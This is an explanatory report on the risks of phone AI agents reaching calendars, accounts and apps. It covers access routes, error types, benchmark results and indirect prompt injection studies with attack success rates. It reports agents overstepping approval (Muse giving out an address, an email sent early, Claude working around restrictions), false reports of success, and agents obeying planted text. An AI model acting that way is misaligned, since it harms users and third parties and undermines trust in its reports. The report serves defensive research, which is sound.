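# Security and reliability risks of giving a phone AI agent access to schedules, accounts and enterprise systems

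## What is a phone agent, and what can it reach?

A phone agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on or through a smartphone on its user's behalf. Unlike a chatbot that explains how to move a meeting, a phone agent can open the calendar and move it. Google, Meta and OpenAI brought such agents to ordinary phone owners in 2026. The agents are both useful and risky because they act with the owner's own accounts. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) quotes Veronica Rivera, a privacy researcher at Georgia Tech, who likens using an agent to giving someone house keys and a to-do list and says the risk "depends on which keys you hand over."

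Take an ordinary request, made on a Tuesday evening: "Move tomorrow's client meeting to Thursday, tell the attendees and rebook my taxi."

### The working loop

A phone agent uses the same kind of large language model as a chatbot, but the software around the model runs it in a loop, so the agent can keep taking steps while the user does something else. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for agents that work by screen automation, operating an app as a person would, by reading its screen and tapping, scrolling and typing.

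To book the taxi, the agent typically works in a loop. Its software captures a screenshot of the taxi app. Some agents also fetch a structured list of the buttons and text fields on the screen, and many draw numbered boxes around everything that can be tapped. The software sends the image to a model that can interpret it, along with the user's request and a record of the steps so far. The model returns a single action in a fixed format, such as tapping element 3 or typing an address. The software converts that action into touch coordinates or keystrokes, the phone carries them out, and the software takes a screenshot of the updated screen. The loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished, an error stops it, or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

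The model chooses each tap after seeing the result of the last, with no sequence written in advance. The user approves an instruction, and the agent works out the steps needed to carry it out. Anything the agent does that the user neither asked for nor approved is an unauthorised action, whether the cause is an error or an attack. The usual safeguard is a confirmation, in which the agent pauses and the user must approve a step before the agent takes it.

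The loop also mixes the user's request with what is on the screen, such as button labels or a stranger's message, and the model reasons about all of it together.

### What one request touches

The request names no app and no account. To carry it out, an agent needs most of the following.

| Part of the task | What the agent reads | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Find the meeting | Wednesday's calendar entries, with their titles, places, notes and attendee lists | Nothing |
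| Move it | Thursday's entries, and perhaps colleagues' free hours in the employer's calendar system | The event's date and time, perhaps a room booking or video link |
| Tell the attendees | Contacts or a company directory, and perhaps the earlier mail or chat thread | Sends a message in the user's name |
| Rebook the taxi | The existing booking, saved addresses, past trips and stored payment card | Cancels one ride and orders another |
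| All of it | Its own chat history and memory, and the logins or credentials that open each account | Adds a record of the task, often on the provider's servers |

To carry out this thirteen-word request, the agent therefore needs access to a calendar, an address book or directory, a mail or chat account, a taxi account and the card behind it. Some of this data belongs to other people, including the attendees' names and messages. Some changes are also easier to reverse than others. The user can quickly move a calendar entry back to Wednesday, but can't unsend a message to a client and may have to pay a fee for a cancelled ride.

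### Four routes of access

How much of each account the agent sees depends on the route it takes.

**Screen automation by a system-level agent.** A system-level agent is built into the phone's operating system and has powers that ordinary apps cannot obtain. On Android, it can operate other apps through a framework called Computer Control. According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, only an assistant preloaded by the manufacturer can hold the necessary permission. The assistant requests a session for up to six apps, and Android shows the user a dialog. If the user agrees, Android runs those apps on a virtual display, a second screen in the background, where the assistant can capture the image and simulate taps, swipes and typing. The apps' developers don't need to change anything for this to work.

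When Google announced the feature for Gemini, its AI assistant, 9to5Google's *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders* reported that Gemini could not reach the rest of the device from this virtual window, and that the window's contents were processed in the cloud. This restricts Gemini to the chosen apps but leaves the contents of those apps open to it. The taxi app opens in the window already signed in, with the user's home address, trip history and payment card saved.

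**Screen automation through an accessibility service or a debugging link.** Developers who have no deal with a manufacturer use tools that Android provides for other purposes. An accessibility service, made for disabled users, lets an ordinary app read and operate other apps' screens once the user switches it on. The debugging link, Android Debug Bridge, is a programmer's tool that lets a computer send commands to a phone by cable or Wi-Fi. Zhang and colleagues studied five open-source agents that run on a computer and control the phone over this link, so the user has to leave debugging enabled.

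This is the broadest of the four routes. The agent works on the phone's real screen, so it can capture whatever appears there, including a private message that arrives during the taxi booking. Android does not restrict the agent to a list of target apps. Some of these agents also save each screenshot in the phone's shared storage before copying it to the computer.

**Functions that apps offer to agents.** AppFunctions, available from Android 16 onwards, let an agent call named operations in an app instead of working through its screen. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* describes a calendar function that takes a title and a start time and returns the new event, and a mail function that takes a search phrase and returns summaries of the matching messages. The developer declares the functions, Android indexes them, and the agent searches the index, picks a function and fills in the values.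 An app may call its own functions freely, but Android lets only authorised system assistants call those of other apps. Matthew McCullough, who runs product management for Android development at Google, said in *The Intelligent OS* (February 2026) that Gemini was already using AppFunctions for calendars, notes and tasks on phones from several manufacturers. So far, other developers can test and publish their functions for Gemini only through a preview programme.

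In practice, AppFunctions differ from screen automation in who decides what the agent can use. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* tells developers that they are "fully in control" with AppFunctions, whereas with Computer Control "the OEM-preloaded assistant is in control" (an OEM is the phone's manufacturer). A calendar developer could offer a function that moves an event and none that deletes one, but an agent working through the app's screen would still find the delete button there.

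A **connected app** is an app or online account that the agent reaches through a programming interface instead of the screen. The user signs in to the service once and approves a list of permissions, such as reading mail or editing a calendar. The service then issues an access token, a digital credential that lets the agent use the account within those limits without the password. Many services now offer their tools to agents through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The traffic runs from server to server, so the agent can keep reading mail while the phone is off.

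A token limits what an agent may do but not how fast it works. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a credit card takes in all its past transactions "within less than seconds". An agent that works through the screen would have to scroll through them, so token access can expose more data when an agent reads in bulk.

Some agents have their own web browser on the provider's computers and sign in to sites as the user. OpenAI's agents, called dots, have been able to do this with saved logins since 2 December 2026, once the user approves, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). OpenAI says that with the password manager 1Password, the model never sees the password. But the approval covers signing in, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears it.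 A signed-in session generally lets the agent do everything the account holder can do on the site, whereas a token might have allowed only part of that.

An agent may combine routes within one task. According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, Gemini uses a connected app where it can and otherwise operates apps through the screen. It could therefore move the client meeting through the calendar's programming interface and rebook the taxi by tapping through the taxi app, with different limits applying to each action.

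### What is on sale in late 2026

Gemini is the clearest case of a system-level agent in wide release, though its screen automation is still in beta. The automation started in March 2026 with six ride and food apps. *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 12 November the list of permitted apps that Google sends to phones had reached 114 on the stable version of Android 17; the other 20 in the title were test entries. Each entry pairs an app's name with its signing certificate, so a counterfeit app would not qualify. The list includes the workplace apps Outlook, Teams and Slack, but the automation does not necessarily work yet in every listed app, and it did not work in Outlook. In Siddiqui's trial on a Galaxy S26 Ultra, Gemini found a restaurant in the Indian delivery app Zomato, chose the dish and the portion, filled the cart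 and left the payment to him.

The same month, Google extended the beta to the UK, India and Japan for adults with a Pixel 10, Pixel 11 or Galaxy S26 (Rijo (2026), *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps*). It also brought Gemini Intelligence, its wider set of AI features for Android, to more phones, including the Motorola Signature 27 (Thirumalai (2026), *Gemini Intelligence*). A second Google agent, which shops, calls businesses and manages the user's day, became free in November, according to Bonggolto (2026), *Google just made its best Gemini agent free*.

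ByteDance released its Doubao agent in China in December 2025, built into ZTE's Nubia M153 phone. Several large Chinese apps soon blocked or restricted it. Zhang and colleagues group Doubao with Xiaomi's XiaoAi and Samsung's Bixby as agents that come with the phone and have privileged access to it.

Apple's assistant, Siri, reaches other developers' apps mainly through App Intents, which are actions the developers declare in advance, much as they do with AppFunctions on Android. Apple has been openly wary of other companies' agents. On 2 October 2026, it said it would add controls to its Mac operating system because agents were gaining access to mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding", Grantham-Philips reported. The announcement covered only the Mac, not the iPhone.

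The remaining products are phone agents in a looser sense, since the user talks to them on a phone but they do their work elsewhere. Meta's Muse, launched in September 2026, runs on cloud computers and asks for access to the user's apps, including Facebook Marketplace. OpenAI launched dots on 29 September. Each dot works from a separate computer in OpenAI's cloud, where it has a browser and can connect to over 4,000 apps through plugins. Its owner can reach it through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams (Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Owners can also text it, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the launch announcement. By 2 December, OpenAI had opened dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide and switched them on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise customers, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. The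 client-meeting request is the kind of task OpenAI advertises. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings and making travel arrangements among the uses OpenAI names.

Instinct is an AI agent that works through messaging apps. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) connected it to WhatsApp and Gmail, and used it to summarise his inbox each morning, watch flight prices and pursue airlines for missing points. An agent like this barely interacts with the phone's operating system, but it has access to the user's mailbox, which is where most people receive password resets for other services.

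### Why Android's older protections fit agents badly

Android protects users from their apps in two main ways. First, it isolates apps from one another. Each app runs as if it were a separate user of the underlying Linux system, with private storage, so a taxi app cannot open a mail app's files. Second, an app needs the user's permission to access shared resources such as contacts, the calendar or location, and the user grants or refuses this access for each app separately.

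App isolation and permissions both work best when each app mostly uses its own data, but a phone agent's job is to move data between apps. It copies a meeting's time and place from the calendar into a taxi app, and the attendees' names from the event into a message. This breaks no isolation rule, because the agent has legitimate access to both apps. The permission system does little to control these transfers either, because it can record that the agent may read the calendar, but not for which request or where the contents may go next.

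Google seems to have noticed the poor fit. In a beta of Android 17, Android Authority found a new "Agents" page among the privacy controls, meant for agents that "can access info or take actions within apps". The page was still empty. Google is stricter about work data. According to its *What's new for enterprise in Android 17*, Android 17 keeps automation out of work profiles, the isolated part of a phone that an employer manages.

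A phone agent with this access can become what computer security calls a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into misusing authority it legitimately holds. The programmer Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a system directory, which also held the billing records. A user without that permission named the billing file as the destination for some output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

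A phone agent can become a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its access on behalf of someone who lacks it. Anybody who knows the user's address can send a calendar invitation, and the agent will read its text while looking for a client meeting. The sender cannot open the user's taxi account or mailbox, but the agent can. Text in the invitation that the agent mistakes for an instruction is an indirect prompt injection, which could also arrive in a message, a web page or a file. Google warns Gemini's users that hidden instructions might lead the agent to place an order without confirmation, change a delivery address or send messages through an app. In Hardy's original example of a confused deputy, a compiler received the file name in a slot meant for file names, whereas a language model receives the user's request and the stranger's invitation as the same kind of input and has to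 judge from the content which to obey.

The traditional remedy is least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the access its current task needs. For the Tuesday-evening request, the agent would be able to view two days of the calendar, edit one event, send one message to the people already on the event's attendee list, and exchange one taxi booking for another. A task-scoped permission is access that a user grants for one task and that ends with the task. An access token for a mailbox, by contrast, usually covers years of mail and remains valid long after Thursday's meeting.

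## How does a phone agent go wrong when nobody is attacking it?

The unauthorised actions that a phone agent takes by mistake fall roughly into four kinds: misreading the request, misreading the screen, going beyond the request, and reporting a task as done when it is not. A safeguard that catches one kind can miss another. For example, a confirmation before sending may stop an agent that goes beyond the request, but it does not prevent a false report afterwards.

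### Four kinds of error

An agent misreads a request when it works towards something the user did not mean. This can happen because people often leave out details. In the client-meeting example, "Rebook my taxi" gives no pickup time or place, and "the attendees" may or may not include a colleague who has already declined. An agent that guesses may carry out the wrong task even if it performs every step correctly. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (Alibaba's MAI-UI Team, 2026) describes an agent for phones and computers and a set of everyday phone tasks for testing it. Some of the tasks lack a detail the agent needs, so it has to notice the gap and ask.

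Misread screens are better documented. The Alibaba team reviewed every failed run of another model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, on real phones and found that misreading the interface was the largest single cause, at 24.7% of failures. Typically, the model mistook the grey hint text in an empty field for text the user had typed, and kept trying to delete it. Pop-ups such as adverts and paywalls accounted for another 18.2%. In a further 9.1%, the model struggled with scroll wheels, sliders and date pickers, swiping the same distance each time and overshooting the target in both directions. Getting stuck on a date picker only wastes time, unless the agent saves a wrong date and moves a meeting to the wrong day.

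An agent goes beyond the request when it understands the goal but takes a step the user did not ask for or had not yet approved. Bhatia was using Instinct to draft a reply to a company's PR representative, and the agent sent the email while he was still working out what to say. Nothing bad came of it, and he has since told it always to ask first. An agent can also go too far when it meets an obstacle. Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, covers cases in which its Claude models acted on real websites in unintended ways. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

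The remaining kind, a false report of success, is common enough that researchers have several names for it. *MobileBench-OL* (2026) calls it early termination, and *MobileGym* (2026) calls it false completion. *MobileGym* counts the runs in which an agent wrongly declares success, whereas *Coati* (2026) measures the share of declared successes that were actually failures. *Coati*'s figure is closer to what a user wants to know, which is how far to trust an agent when it reports that a task is done.

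### The Muse sale

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who regularly reviews consumer technology, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Meta's agent Muse handle the buyers. He told Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, that he went into it "like a guinea pig". Within a day, according to Grantham-Philips of the Associated Press, Muse had agreed a sale, arranged a pickup and given the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse messaged him from Robb's account, "Yep, I'm here!" Robb was not there, and didn't know about the visit until Muse told him afterwards.

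At first, nobody outside Meta could tell whether this was an error. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs replied publicly that he was looking into the case, and that in similar reports Meta had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out that the screenshots could not show whether there was an error, since Muse might have done exactly what Robb had authorised.

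Robb learned from Meta that Muse had disclosed his pickup address largely because of "always allow" permissions he granted when he first gave it access to his Marketplace profile. He had also put the address in a template for the agent's replies to buyers. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer or giving out the address.

The address is therefore a borderline case, because Muse went beyond the request as Robb understood it but stayed within a permission he had given. The message to the buyer is easier to judge because it was false regardless of what Robb had permitted. It resembles a false report of success, except that Muse sent it to the buyer instead of the user. In a third error, Muse seemingly suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than his minimum for another item he was selling, so it either misread his instruction or lost track of it. Meta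 acknowledged the pricing error without explaining it. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Muse misread a screen.

TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* also alleges that the agent browsed a writer's texts without consent and then misdescribed what it was doing. This claim deserves less weight than the keyboard sale, where the seller and the company eventually agreed on the explanation for the address. None of these cases gives an error rate, since the sales and emails that went smoothly did not make the news.

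### Why long tasks are fragile

Even a small chance of error per step adds up over a long task. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. A 30-step task would therefore succeed about 74% of the time if each step were 99% reliable, and about 21% of the time if each were 95% reliable.

Thirty steps is a realistic length for a phone task. In one of Alibaba's demonstrations, Qwen-UI-Agent took 27 steps to find an address in a map app, pick the most popular café nearby in a second app and summarise what people recommend there from a third. To get a 30-step task right nine times out of ten, an agent would need to make no more than about one error in every 285 steps.

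The formula relies on two assumptions that don't hold for phone agents. One is that errors are independent. In practice they cluster, because a confusing screen tends to produce several in a row. In 14.3% of Qwen 3.7 Plus's failures, the model repeated an action that had no useful effect or went back and forth between two screens. For a given average error rate, clustering makes the formula too pessimistic, because the errors are concentrated in a few runs and more runs finish without errors.

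The formula also assumes that any error makes the task fail, but agents can recover from errors. If an agent gets 95% of its steps right and notices and fixes four out of five of its mistakes, only 1% of steps leave an uncorrected error. Its chance of finishing 30 steps rises from 21% to 74%, the same as for an agent that gets 99% of steps right and fixes none of its mistakes.

In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how well phone agents recover after going off course. They ran eleven models on 169 tasks in Chinese apps on physical Android phones, with two versions of each instruction and a limit of 15 actions. They mapped each app's screens as a graph to see when an agent strayed from every valid route and whether it came back. Agents recovered from between 56% and 86% of their detours, depending on the model and the instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the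 most tasks, at 63.9%, but had the lowest recovery score, which combines how often and how quickly a model gets back on course. It also strayed less than most of the others, so its detours may have been harder to escape.

Of the 1,294 successful runs, 51% contained at least one detour or loop. A detour is harmless if the agent only opens the wrong menu, but in a mail app it could include opening somebody else's message or leaving a half-written draft.

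*AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested recovery more directly. It took 80 runs in which an agent had made a first, recoverable error, restored the phone to the state just after the error, and had various agents continue from there. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 55% of the tasks when it started afresh and 50% when it started after the error. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, a model specialised in operating screens, dropped from 56% to 32.5%. Switching on reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Terra's recovery rate from 27.5% to 45% but lowered Gemini Flash 3.0's from 41% to 27.5%.

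An agent can repair only the errors it notices. If it reads the wrong date early in the client-meeting task, it may carry out every later step correctly and still tell the attendees the wrong day and book a taxi for it. That is one failed step in the formula, but the user has three things to correct, including a message already sent to other people.

### How often agents succeed

The most widely used test is AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks on a simulated phone where a program checks whether the phone ends up in the right state. Developers now report scores above 90%, but other researchers often get lower ones. FinalRun's developers reported 97.4%. When Lim and colleagues ran the same agent using Gemini Flash 3.0, it completed 71.6% of the tasks, though the choice of model may explain part of the drop. *Coati* found a similar gap for agents that report around 90%, and attributed it to deliberate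 choices in its test set-up rather than to the underlying model.

Real phones add expired logins, adverts and content that changes from day to day, but the difficulty of tests on them evidently varies. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) reports 82.6% for its agent on AndroidWorld and 42.0% on its own stricter test with physical devices. Alibaba's Qwen-UI-Agent scored higher on physical phones, with 82.1% on MobileWorld, a simulated test with long tasks across several apps, and 92.2% on MobileWorld-Real, which has 409 tasks on physical phones.

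| Test | Agent or model | Tasks completed | Source (all 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (simulated) | MobileRun with Gemini Flash 3.0 | 81.9% | Lim and colleagues, October |
| AndroidWorld (simulated) | Artemis with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 77.6% | *Coati*, November |
| AndroidWorld (simulated) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.5% | Lim and colleagues, October |
| MobileWorld (simulated) | Qwen-UI-Agent | 82.1% | *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, July |
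| MobileWorld (simulated) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1% | *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, July |
| MobileWorld (simulated) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.5% | *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, July |
| MobileWorld-Real (physical) | Qwen-UI-Agent | 92.2% | *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, July |
| MobileWorld-Real (physical) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.4% | *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, July |
| GraceBench (physical, 15 actions) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.9% | Zhang, Liang and colleagues, October |
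| HyMobileWorld (physical) | HyMobileAgent | 42.0% | *HyMobileAgent*, July |

None of these tests includes the newest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had released by early December 2026, which may well do better. Scores in the table also depend heavily on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.4% on one set of physical phones and 63.9% on another.

The 92.2% success rate calls for some caution. Alibaba built both the agent and the test, and the test excludes runs that failed because of environment problems, such as a network fault or an expired login. Five AI judges decide by majority vote whether each remaining run succeeded. Their verdicts matched those of human experts in 92.8% of 666 runs, so the judges disagreed with the experts about as often as the agent failed.

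An average success rate also doesn't show how reliably an agent can repeat a task. In *Coati*'s trials, Artemis averaged a 77.6% success rate over three attempts at each task but solved only 69.8% of the tasks all three times. An agent that has booked the right taxi once may therefore fail at the same booking later.

### Rare errors and lasting harm

A success rate treats a run that stops harmlessly the same as one that pays the wrong person. *LegacyWorld* (2026), which tests agents on older workplace software instead of phones, records both whether the agent finished the job and whether it left the system's data in an acceptable state. A run that fails safely may be better than one that reports success but leaves wrong data behind. *MobileGym* likewise counts unexpected side effects separately from failures. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails harmlessly could be a better choice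 than one that succeeds 95% of the time but occasionally messages the wrong client.

The phone tests are weakest on the actions that can do the most harm. For ethical reasons, Zhang, Liang and colleagues had their agents stop before making payments, placing orders, or changing accounts or permissions. MobileWorld-Real excludes tasks that depend on a particular bank card, past order or shopping cart, because testers could not reliably restore those conditions. A high score on either test is therefore weak evidence of how an agent handles purchases.

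The tests are also too small to rule out rare harmful actions. Suppose an agent completed 409 tasks, the number in MobileWorld-Real, without one harmful action. At 95% confidence, its true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as 0.73%, or about one in 137 tasks. At that rate, someone who gives the agent ten tasks a day would see about 27 harmful actions a year. This estimate also assumes that the test tasks resemble the user's own.

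How much harm a mistake does depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. Roy Ka-Wei Lee writes in The Straits Times' *Your own personal AI agent. What could possibly go wrong?* (2026) that a user can ignore a chatbot's poor recommendation, but an assistant that misunderstands could disclose sensitive information before the user notices. When Lim and colleagues returned the phone to the moment before an error in their experiments, success rose by about 9 percentage points if the error came in the first three steps, and by about 3 points if it came after seven or more. Outside the laboratory, resetting the phone would not reverse the error's effects on other people or other companies' systems.

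Even if an app lets the sender delete a message from both phones, the recipient may already have read it. A payment may be recoverable, but that takes time and depends on the seller or the bank. Both problems get worse when the agent falsely reports success, because a user who believes all is well won't recall the message or cancel the order in time.

A disclosure is the hardest mistake to reverse, since nobody can make another person forget what they have learned. The buyer still knows where Robb lives, even though Robb told Muse not to agree to any more pickups without asking him and later disconnected it from most of his apps.

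## Can a message, calendar invitation or web page take control of the agent?

Yes. In tests published in 2026, phone agents followed instructions that researchers had planted in messages, calendar entries and web pages. The share of attacks that worked ranged from almost none to nearly all, depending on the set-up. Researchers have also misdirected the released version of Gemini with calendar invitations and notifications, and Google has fixed the flaws they reported. Unlike Muse's accidental errors in the keyboard sale, an attack lets an outsider choose the harmful action and try again if it fails.

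### Why an agent can take a stranger's text for an order

In the client-meeting task, the model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the notes in Wednesday's calendar entry as one long input. Developers mark where each part begins and train their models to put the developer and the user ahead of outside text. A trained model tends to respect that order, but the training doesn't guarantee it. Unlike Android's permission check, which refuses an unauthorised app every time, the model determines whether to follow a stranger's text by the same process it uses to choose the next tap, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

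An agent can't solve this by ignoring every outside instruction, because the user would want it to follow some of them. Suppose the client's invitation asks visitors to use the north entrance and to allow ten minutes for security. An agent rebooking the taxi should act on both points, although the user mentioned neither. If the same invitation asked for a copy of the user's other appointments, the agent should refuse. These requests come from the same sender in the same field, so the agent has to work out which ones the user would want it to follow. *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes outside content as something the agent needs to finish the task and an attacker can write in.

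*Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) lists what a secure agent would have to do. It would keep the user's goal fixed, treat what it reads as data rather than instructions, remember which app and field each piece of text came from, and take only the steps that the request needs. Many agents lose track of where text came from early on, because they work from a structured list of what is on the screen, in which a button label and a stranger's note are both text. The list can also contain text that the user cannot see.

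### Why phones are exposed

Strangers write much of what a phone agent reads. They can send the user calendar invitations, emails and texts, and the emails and texts also appear as notifications. They also write web pages, product listings and social media posts. An attacker who uses these channels doesn't need to install anything on the phone or break into an account. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, argued that an attacker needs neither expensive hardware nor knowledge of the assistant's inner workings.

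Planted text can also take effect days after it arrives. For example, a calendar invitation may go unread by the agent until the user asks what is on this week. Chen and colleagues classify stored records, such as calendar entries and downloaded files, as a separate route of attack because an agent tends to treat them as established facts, even if an outsider wrote them.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a group from AI companies and government institutes, describe the same exposure in agents that handle emails, documents and code. Phones also add hands-free use and notifications from dozens of apps. In SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), Or Yair points out that people are most likely to have notifications read aloud when they are not holding the phone, such as while driving. They then know only what the assistant tells them about a message.

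### How often agents followed planted text

Chen and colleagues published the broadest phone test in August 2026. They adapted everyday tasks from MobileWorld, the simulated phone test, into 142 tasks that each included an attack. The tasks used 13 Android apps, including mail, messages, calendar, files, a shopping app and a workplace chat app. The user's request was always harmless. The attacker could plant only text that an outsider might plausibly get onto a phone, and could not alter the request or the agent's instructions. The planted text reached the agent through messages, web pages, community posts, stored records or the replies of connected tools.

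After each run, a program inspected the phone to see what had happened, for example whether an email had gone to the attacker's address. An AI judge settled the unclear cases, and it agreed with human reviewers on 92.1% of the 76 they checked. Every run received one of five labels:

- Executed: the agent carried out the whole attack.
- Partial: it carried out some of the attack.
- Defended: it resisted and finished the user's task.
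- Stalled: it resisted but did not finish the task.
- Run failed: it never reached the planted text.

The attack success rate is the share of valid runs in which the attack worked at least partly:

Attack success rate = (executed + partial) ÷ (all tasks − failed runs)

Gemini 3 Pro, the most vulnerable of the six models, reached the planted text in 130 of the 142 tasks. Of those 130, it executed the attack fully in 76 and partly in 11, a combined rate of 66.9%. It resisted the attack in 39 (30.0%) and stalled in the other 4.

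The last two columns of this table recalculate the results in other ways, from the same counts.

| Model | Failed runs | Executed + partial | Attack success rate | Counting full attacks only | As a share of all 142 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | 76 + 11 | 66.9% | 58.5% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18 | 59 + 5 | 51.6% | 47.6% | 45.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24 | 46 + 12 | 49.2% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
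| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 40 + 17 | 47.5% | 33.3% | 40.1% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 36 | 39 + 8 | 44.3% | 36.8% | 33.1% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 53 | 29 + 7 | 40.4% | 32.6% | 25.4% |

The treatment of failed runs matters most for MAI-UI-8B, a small model specialised in operating screens, which failed to reach the planted text in 53 tasks. Counting those runs as safe would give an attack success rate of 25.4% and make the model look far more secure than it is. Leaving them out raises the rate to 40.4%.

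Leaving them out also makes the models harder to compare, because each model's rate now covers a different set of tasks. MAI-UI-8B's 89 valid tasks are the ones it could navigate, and they are probably easier on average than Gemini 3 Pro's 130. A fair comparison would use only the tasks in which every model reached the planted text. The table is therefore weak evidence that small specialised models resist attacks better, and Chen and colleagues also warn against drawing that conclusion from it.

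Counting partial attacks also changes the models' ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 17, more than any other model. If only full attacks are counted, its rate falls to 33.3%, below GUI-Owl's.

Attacks in messages addressed to the user worked well against all four general-purpose models. Chen and colleagues suggest that emails and texts seem authoritative, so agents rarely question them. Attacks in the replies of connected tools worked least often. Agents were most easily led to disrupt the user's work, write false information or disclose sensitive data, all of which can look like routine office tasks. Most were better at refusing to expose someone's whereabouts or pass on harmful content. Attacks on the user's money worked unusually well only against Gemini 3 Pro.

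### What a warning changes

Chen and colleagues first tested the models without any safety instructions. They then added a warning that content in apps is untrusted and repeated the test with two models.

With the warning, Qwen3.5's attack success rate fell from 51.6% to 37.0%. The number of full or partial attacks fell from 64 to 47, while stalled tasks rose from 2 to 20 and safely completed tasks barely changed, from 58 to 60. The warning mostly turned successful attacks into stalled tasks. Gemini 3 Flash improved a little more. Its attack success rate fell from 57.9% to 41.5%, while its stalled tasks rose from 5 to 19 and its safely completed tasks from 48 to 53.

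An abandoned task is usually much better for the user than a leaked file. But every task in this test contained an attack, so the results don't show how often a warned agent would abandon a task when the invitation is harmless.

Combining the warning with a scanner for suspicious text and a check before risky actions added little. It brought Qwen3.5's rate down to 35.7%, with 24 stalled tasks. The scanner was good at catching blatant attempts to override the agent's instructions, but much worse at catching text that read like a normal part of the task, which is what a careful attacker would write.

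More reasoning didn't help either. Gemini 3 Flash followed planted text more often with its reasoning mode on (57.9%) than off (51.2%). Partial attacks rose from 4 to 16, while stalled tasks fell from 12 to 5, possibly because a model that reasons at length tries to reconcile a suspicious instruction with the user's request where a simpler one would give up. Qwen3.5 also did no better inside a more elaborate agent with separate components for planning and checking its actions, where the rate was 52.3%.

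### How far an attack gets

A single success rate hides the runs in which an agent starts to follow an attacker and then stops. *Not an A11y*, also from August 2026, separates the stages with three measures, each a share of all trials:

- Context drift: the agent adopts the planted instruction in its reasoning or plan. Merely quoting the text to the user doesn't count.
- Unauthorised action: the agent takes at least one step towards the attacker's goal, such as opening an app that the task doesn't need.
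- Attack success: the agent reaches the goal and reveals the information that the attacker asked for.

Deivasigamani and colleagues ran 420 trials on physical Android phones. They tested two open-source agent frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, each with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B. In nearly all trials, the attacker tried to make the agent leave its task and do something harmless, which was to look up the phone's software build number.

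The overall attack success rate ranged from 15.0%, for Mobile-Use with Qwen3.6, to 82.2%, for MobileRun with Gemma 4. The table shows the three routes an outsider could use most easily.

| Where the text was | MobileRun, Gemma 4 | MobileRun, Qwen3.6 | Mobile-Use, Gemma 4 | Mobile-Use, Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 80% | 25% | 80% | 0% |
| Calendar entry | 70% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
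| Web page | 95% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| All routes tested | 82.2% | 54.4% | 75.0% | 15.0% |

The calendar result for Mobile-Use with Qwen3.6 shows why it is useful to measure more than whether an attack succeeds. No attack succeeded in five trials, but the agent adopted the planted instruction in three and took a step towards the attacker's goal in two. With a different goal, such as sending a message, one step might have been enough to cause harm.

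Deivasigamani and colleagues acknowledge that five trials per setting are too few for precise rates. Each trial moves the result by 20 percentage points, and an attack that fails all five times could still have a true success rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The MobileRun figures in the table are somewhat more reliable because each pools 20 trials across four settings. The broad pattern is clearer than any single figure. Qwen3.6 resisted attacks better than Gemma 4 in both frameworks, and planted web pages worked against every combination of model and framework.

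The overall figures for the two frameworks are not quite comparable because MobileRun's average includes a ninth route, tampering with a guidance file that only MobileRun uses, and this attack succeeded every time. On the eight shared routes, attacks on MobileRun succeeded 80.0% of the time with Gemma 4 and 48.8% with Qwen3.6, compared with 75.0% and 15.0% for Mobile-Use. The choice of framework therefore made little difference with Gemma 4 but a large one with Qwen3.6. One of the shared routes also requires a malicious app on the phone, which is a different kind of attack from a stranger's message.

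Screenshots were an unreliable safeguard. Giving Gemma 4 a screenshot as well as the text list cut the attack success rate from 89% to 62% in MobileRun's planning mode, but raised it from 85% to 90% in direct mode.

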